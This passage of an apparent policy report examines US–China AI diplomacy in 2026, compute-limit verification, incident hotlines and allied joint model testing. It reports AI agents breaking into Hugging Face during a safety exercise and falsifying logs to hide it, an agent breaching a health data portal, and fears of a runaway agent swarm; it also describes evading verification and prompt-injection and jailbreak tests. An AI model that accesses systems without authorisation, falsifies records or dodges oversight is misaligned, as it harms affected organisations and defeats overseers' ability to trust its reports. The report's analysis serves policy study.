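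Joint papers also appear to be better than average, according to *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024). This may be partly because strong researchers look for strong partners abroad. If collaboration itself improves research, it would also improve capability research, which is what RAND worries about.

In Ding's account of the nuclear cases, complex technology passed between countries only where their scientists had close ties. AI researchers seem to have such ties already, at least in universities. But co-authorship counts cover work that both sides were free to publish, so they are weak evidence of whether engineers at OpenAI and Alibaba could work together on unpublished methods, or whether their governments would let them.

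### One project through all four risks

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will use more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model, and that their engineers will jointly develop a way to prove compliance. The number of calculations in a training run is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the top speed of each chip, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and $t$ is the time.

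A developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ calculations per second. The chips run at 40% of their top speed, so the training takes $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. The developer would like to keep the 40% secret because it shows how good its engineers are. Inspectors don't need that figure, because even at full speed the chips could have performed only $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, which is below the limit. They only need to confirm the number of chips and days.

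With 20,000 chips this no longer works. The true figure would be $6.2 \times 10^{25}$, still within the limit, but at full speed the chips could have reached $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, so the inspectors need evidence of what the chips were doing. A developer has to reveal more as the capacity of its hardware gets closer to the limit.

The project would almost certainly not make AI more capable everywhere, because measuring a training run doesn't improve the resulting model.

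The results could help the rival. If China learned that an impressive American model had taken only $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, it would know that such a model could be built with so little computation, and might search harder for the method. The partners can avoid this by designing the proof to show only that the run was below the limit, as the count does in the case with 10,000 chips.

Protecting secrets is the bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but inspections are labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. They also bring a rival's experts into the building. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative that can show a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier work with one family of these proofs did not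 hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

A newer approach monitors a computing cluster's external connection instead of its individual chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that passes between the cluster and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it no longer matches if somebody changes the data afterwards. The method does not need a processor that both countries trust. The fingerprints are raw evidence of how the developer used the cluster, and inspectors would still have to compare them with the developer's account. The partners could develop all this without opening a working data centre. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing verification methods on a shared research cluster, where there would be fewer secrets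 to expose.

An engineer from either country could hide a flaw in the tool that makes an oversized run look legal. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would help, and each country could also build its own copy of the tool from the published design. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. Hardware is harder to check than code. The strictest audits experts have described include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, those experts do not think audits that strict are feasible yet.

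The method must also deal with undeclared chips, because a perfect record of one cluster proves little if the developer has another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to track the specialised chips used for AI, but leaves open whether large numbers of ordinary consumer chips could also be used to break an agreement. One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from that server.

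*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as non-invasive and proposes using export controls to test methods that could later support international agreements. This would suit the United States, which would get some use from the research even if no agreement followed. It would be much less attractive to China, the main target of those controls. If Chinese engineers helped improve a method for locating chips, Washington could use it to find chips smuggled into China.

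## What the United States and China agreed to share in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to share information about AI by holding talks and setting up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They have not signed an AI treaty, and by early December neither had announced giving the other a safety method, test or tool. Several of the most striking reports about the talks come from only one side.

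| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What rests on one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing specific on AI | A "protocol" on best practices (US) |
| New York, 20 September | A first dialogue on AI | A US proposal for incident notices (US) |
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Xi's liking for the term "super intelligence" and for leaving AI policy as it is (US) |
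| Shenzhen, 19 November | More cooperation on AI, in general terms | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" (US) |

### From Geneva to Beijing

The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023 and sent delegations to Switzerland the following year. Four people who attended the Swiss talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed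 little interest in continuing.

It changed its position in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in Beijing the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

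The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and that he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. This aim roughly matches Bucknall and colleagues' warning that governments use standards to favour their own side. His position does not fit neatly with Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader gives something up only if it is worried enough about losing. A government confident of its lead can hold talks, but it has little reason to make concessions for an agreement.

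### September

In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. China was not involved in either case, but the incidents gave both governments a concrete example of something they might one day have to explain to each other. The two governments were already preparing talks, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had relayed news of the plan on 21 July.

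On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system of notices for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but didn't explain how it would work. Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. The ministry's statement, as it appears in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, places the dialogue within the regular trade consultations and contains nothing about incident notices. The same officials discuss runaway AI agents and bargain over tariffs, so either side may be tempted to use one subject as leverage in the other.

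The two presidents sounded different on the day of the Washington summit. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump had told the United Nations two days earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while his Treasury secretary was proposing a formal channel with Beijing.

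The two governments' documents agree more closely than the speeches do. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet of 25 September, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. SI is the Trump administration's name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the fact sheet with the next day's Chinese text, which matches it almost word for word except that it uses the term AI. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

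These two statements are the firmest result of the year, because each government has publicly committed itself to the same things. Both are very short, and neither defines an incident, names the officials at each end of the channel or sets a date for it to open. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet a few hours later, but parallel press statements fall well short of what diplomats usually mean by a formal agreement.

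Bessent later suggested topics for the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue the same week, but added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, an idea Trump had just rejected.

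### Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations slightly before the November meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not make clear whether it was working yet.

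Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

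Beijing has been vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of what would count as human involvement under Bessent's version. A commander might have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, which makes a big difference when software picks hundreds of targets a day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

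The military understanding may be real. Xi accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent had little to gain from inventing a promise that Beijing could deny. But it is hard to hold either country to a promise that Bessent has described on television and Beijing has not repeated.

### Sharing news of an incident

A government uses an incident channel to tell the other that something has happened, perhaps what caused it, and whether more is coming. It need not reveal how the AI system works or how to make one safer. The experts VOA interviewed expected the two countries to set up notifications but did not expect them to cooperate on technology. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead.

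Even notifications take some machinery. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, described to VOA what both governments would need. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Each country requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.
2. The two governments agree on a threshold above which one must notify the other.
3. Technical staff on each side receive the notices and judge what they mean.
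4. The gravest cases go straight to the leaders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

A government can't pass on a warning it never received, and most of the countries the World Internet Conference assessed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the plan.

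The second step is harder. Triolo would set the threshold at an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese university's website without authorisation would trigger a notice under Triolo's rule, but probably not under the standard Chan expects. A low threshold would produce many reports of harmless incidents and regularly show each side the other's mistakes, which companies will resist. With a high threshold, the first message may come after the damage. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

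### What a message is worth

The channel's main purpose is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, so its value depends on whether the recipient believes the message.

Suppose Chinese investigators find American AI agents inside a power company's network, and at first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. Washington sends word that it was an accident. The Chinese think that Washington would send such a message 90% of the time after a real accident, and 50% of the time after an attack, as a cover story. The chance that they are looking at an attack is now

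$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 0.12$$

The message has reduced their suspicion from 20% to 12%. But if they believe that an attacker would always send the cover story, their suspicion is 22% after the message, which is no improvement. These numbers are invented, but an assurance alone does little between governments that expect each other to lie.

An American company would do more by handing over evidence, such as records of what its agents were told to do, which an attacker would find harder to fake. But in the Hugging Face case, the agents had falsified logs, so investigators would need records that the agents couldn't access. Such records may also reveal how a company builds and directs its agents. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

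Once a channel exists, a failure to call is also evidence. With the first set of numbers, it would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to 56%, because an innocent government would nearly always have called. A neglected hotline is therefore dangerous, and earlier ones have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

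Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that the two countries need only admit that they share vulnerabilities to set up the mechanism, and don't have to trust each other first. He is right about setting it up, and agreed contacts and definitions would save time in a crisis. But how much a message reassures its recipient will still depend on what the recipient can check.

### Has any safety technology changed hands?

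There is no public sign that the two governments are sharing AI safety technology. Bessent's "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" come closest. These could include written procedures for when in development a company should test a model and who should see the results, which Bucknall and colleagues consider among the least risky things to share. They could also include the actual questions in a test for biological weapons skill, or techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, which are close to the other end of their scale. Officials have not described what they intend to exchange. If they start with written procedures, the exchange will be safe but may add little, since many developers have already published much of this material.

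Technology does cross the border without governments, as RLHF did. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend the company during the incident there, but the models' safeguards had blocked the requests. The team then fought the attack with an open model from China, which isn't safety technology in the narrow sense but served a protective purpose. Delangue has a commercial interest in promoting openness, and the lesson he drew supports it. The episode still counts against the assumption that useful help can only pass from the leading country to the one behind.

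The best-known AI attack of the year came from agents built with an American laboratory's models, although Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI attack one sees comes from Chinese models. He also said that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

### Amodei's three steps and Sacks's objection

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a larger arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His second is that the Hugging Face agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

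His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended something similar for the industry.

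The first step matters for the third because a government that promises another country that its companies will respect a limit has to be able to see what those companies are doing. Evaluators inside them are one way to do that. China would still have to believe evaluators whom American companies had let in, and the United States would need some counterpart in China.

Amodei also calls his theory of how safety technology spreads a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them, and asking recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. But he does not want to share everything. In the same essay he calls for coordination with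 China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in September he promised that the United States need not lose its lead by pacing.

The obvious difficulty is what China would get in return. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard accepts a fixed gap because the leader keeps giving it technology. But Amodei rules out the concession China most wants, looser chip controls, which Roytburg reports were one of Xi's main requests in September. Amodei could answer that China would also be safer from a runaway swarm. That is true, but China would get much of that protection even if only the American companies slowed down.

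David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects more bluntly that the two countries don't trust each other and have no way to verify what the other does. This is a strong objection to a limit on training, because undeclared chips are a serious problem for the verification methods discussed earlier. It is a much weaker objection to exchanging safety methods, since the recipient can test a method for itself. The objection applies to only some uses of the incident channel. A warning that a certain kind of agent is escaping from its test environment is useful even from a distrusted source, because engineers can check for the problem themselves. But an assurance that an intrusion was accidental needs the evidence that Sacks thinks nobody can get.

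Trump's own resistance is less about verification. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) again reported the two presidents on opposite sides. When Trump spoke of moderate regulation a day later, he meant rules that he and Xi would work out together, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other.

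### Why Beijing suspects containment

Chinese officials did not read Amodei's essay as an offer. In it, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. KPBS reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering. Chinese leaders do worry about AI, but a senior security official attributed much of the danger to "certain nations" that use their advantage to hold others back.

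The suspicion predates the essay. Asia Times (2026) found that in July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that tighter controls would follow. The prediction about controls was correct. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip restrictions partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through computing power. Many proposals for verifying an agreement rest on the same idea. Chinese negotiators therefore have some reason to be wary when told that counting chips would make both countries safer, because Washington has already used this idea to restrict chips.

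American companies openly connect safety with staying ahead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that whether they keep their lead in computing power depends largely on their own choices. A company can hold this view and sincerely want Chinese models to be safer, but from Beijing it is hard to distinguish that wish from the desire to stay ahead.

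Other countries share the worry. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not be used to deny countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with the developing world. This gives China an audience for the charge that American safety proposals protect a few American companies.

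Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese state research institute on international relations, proposes that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks but not share model parameters or core technology. An American official could accept nearly all of this. The channel also needs shared terms, because it can't work until both sides mean the same thing by "incident." But the proposal could exclude know-how that might prevent the next incident, such as a training method that makes agents less inclined to cheat, if a government decides that the method is part of its core technology.

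### Copying, chips and China's draft controls

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, noted that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

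Both can be partly right, because distillation is an ordinary method and the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. If the accusation is true, giving a rival access to a finished model is riskier than proposals for sharing AI's benefits assume, because the rival can train a competing model on its answers. American developers then have a reason to restrict access and to show less of how their models reason, which would leave outside safety researchers with less to study.

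On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the strongest Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and that Chinese firms have ordered few of them. The rental rule could hurt China more than the limits on purchases, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

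China threatened countermeasures but held back. On 24 November it extended a pause on its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* partly attributes this restraint to Xi's wish for calm before a leadership congress in 2027.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a Chinese draft of 16 October that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

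The exemption matters a good deal for safety research because a Chinese laboratory that publishes a way to detect deception in a model, or releases the code, can still send it anywhere. The exemption does not cover an unpublished method that falls under a listed technology. Engineers from the two countries who wanted to fix a fault together before publishing anything might need permission from both governments. So the draft would leave open publication, the simplest way to share safety technology, but could obstruct direct collaboration, which lets engineers pass on tacit knowledge.

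The talks have continued despite these disputes. The September agreement followed the copying accusation, and a friendly summit followed the November chip rules. In 2024, by contrast, the argument over export controls displaced the discussion of AI risk. This is some evidence that the two governments can now keep the subjects separate, but it may only mean that the talks have required very little of either government. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

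### What could come next

Amodei told the Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a version of the alert system. Starting there is easier, but it leaves them with a channel for announcing accidents and no shared means of preventing them.

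ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* suggests a modest remedy, which is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A person who wants to turn an AI-designed pathogen into a real one will probably need to buy from a company that makes DNA or RNA to order. To screen an order, the company compares it with databases of dangerous sequences, checks the customer, and refuses or delays anything suspicious. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a customer they turn away can try a less careful one. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so an American rule alone would leave a large gap.

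The proposal avoids most of the obstacles to other kinds of sharing. Screening does not make AI models more capable, the DNA companies pay for it, and a government could check a foreign supplier by placing a test order, without seeing any model weights. The databases are more sensitive, because a good list of dangerous sequences is also useful to an attacker. Screening would also catch only one kind of harm and would not stop an uncontrolled AI agent on a network. But it would be a safeguard in use in both countries, which the dialogue has not yet produced.

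The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Trump and Xi have another chance to reach an agreement at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), less than a month before their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

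## How allied governments test models and fund research together

Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models. Nine countries and the European Union have exchanged such practices since November 2024 through a network of AI safety institutes, and have run tests together. Three of the nine, led by the United Kingdom, pay into the Alignment Project, a common fund for safety research. Most of these governments are allies, so their experience shows how much countries will share when they have little reason to suspect each other.

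### The network and its new name

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. About a year later, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the change as a new focus on the science of testing. UK AISI coordinates the network in 2026.

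The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A network devoted to measurement is probably easier for the Trump administration to accept than one that seems to be writing international safety rules. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Its parent agency, the American standards agency NIST (2026), said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

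### Three joint tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for every joint exercise the network had published by October 2026 and found three.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| February 2025 (languages) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | More than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks |
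| July 2025 (agents) | Four unnamed models, two for each group of tasks | 9 for fraud and leaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; two public sets of hacking tasks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. They gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and at first got different results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model solved 96.4% of the problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The three teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had first counted were faults in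 the test.

The teams deliberately used different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 73.3 in the British test. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, only the American team would have reported that this model needed them, even though none of the three teams had made a mistake.

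Separate tests can't reveal either problem. In 2024 the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports. Two institutes that run different tests check more things, but if one of them makes an error like Singapore's, the other has no matching figure that would expose it. Joint testing can miss errors too, because three teams that all used the same faulty program would have agreed on the same wrong number.

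### Testing in other languages

Singapore and Japan led the language tests in February 2025, while the UK led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Privacy was an exception, with one model's rate of acceptable answers about 14 percentage points lower in English than in its best other language.

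A third AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes then checked its verdicts in their own languages. Its verdicts differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Developers and governments rely on AI judges because people can't read every answer in a large test, so this kind of error could affect many other results.

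The institutes also found faults that a translation program would miss. Canada's team checked the Cantonese prompts, one of which was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped would have broken no law there, so a test of whether a model breaks the law has to specify which country's law applies.

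### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the testers asked the agent to commit a crime, and in others they hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

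These figures measure more than safe behaviour, because an agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or, in one group of tasks, couldn't work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Small differences between languages also mean little, because with only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

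The clearest result again concerned the AI judges. The two used this time disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They performed worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. In one task, somebody asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Errors this frequent can change a conclusion. If a judge wrongly passed another 28% of the tasks, the weaker agent's score would rise from 23% to 51%.

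Disagreement had been lower in February, and agents' behaviour is harder to assess than a written answer. But the organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that people used for their own assessments, so that the verdicts would not influence them. This change may explain part of the increase in disagreement.

The UK led the tests of hacking skill, and Australia and the EU also ran models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the limit on how much text an agent could process per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the testers' virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model could have worked around the faults, but a government that looked only at the scores might have underestimated how dangerous these models were.

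### What the members share and what they hold back

The members share many of their testing tools and methods. They publish translated prompts and scoring methods through Singapore's Moonshot, and the UK's Inspect is free to use. The leading institutes wrote guides for the people who assess answers and built calculators that turn the assessments into scores. In February 2025, France contributed a cybersecurity test from its own internal work, the closest any member came to sharing technology the others couldn't have downloaded.

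In July 2026 the network published its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It helps outside testers choose an existing test, run it and find errors in the code. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. The guide therefore avoids most of the subjects that Bucknall and colleagues consider risky to share. The exception is its advice on drawing out a model's best performance.

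The Canadian institute has proposed that testers should publish their purpose and methods but withhold effective jailbreaks and sensitive test questions about biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding questions also stops developers from training a model on them, which would raise the model's score without improving the model.

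The network also conceals which model got which score. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and the institutes say they were studying methods, not ranking products. But a hospital choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 can't learn from the report which had weaker safeguards.

Know-how spreads unevenly within the network. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether these countries wanted a larger role. The pilot's most useful lessons came when engineers went through each other's code, which suggests what these countries may have missed. A country that only translates prompts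 gets less of this tacit knowledge, even though it can download the same software.

### Access depends on Washington and the companies

The joint exercises mostly used models whose weights anyone can download. An institute needs the developer's consent to test the newest models before their release, and in 2026 the UK found that it could not count on getting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic did not put that model through UK testing before release. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

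Washington reversed this policy in October. When Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as being very confident that the UK would be able to test the latest models.

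One commentator cited by The Next Web thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, it could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The policy also had a drawback for the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers UK AISI more capable overall than CAISI, so for some weeks the US government kept American models from what may be the best public testers available.

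The dispute is also relevant to Ding's explanation of why the United States shared some nuclear safety technology and withheld the rest. British and American testers had strong ties and had worked together for two years, which should make sharing feasible under Ding's theory, but Washington blocked it for political reasons.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Alignment researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million and for help from UK AISI's scientists. According to DIGIT, the offer also included investment from private funders and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

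The partners now include:

- public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia, including the AI institutes of all three countries;
- four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
- foundations, charities and investors such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gives no figure for Microsoft's. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each.

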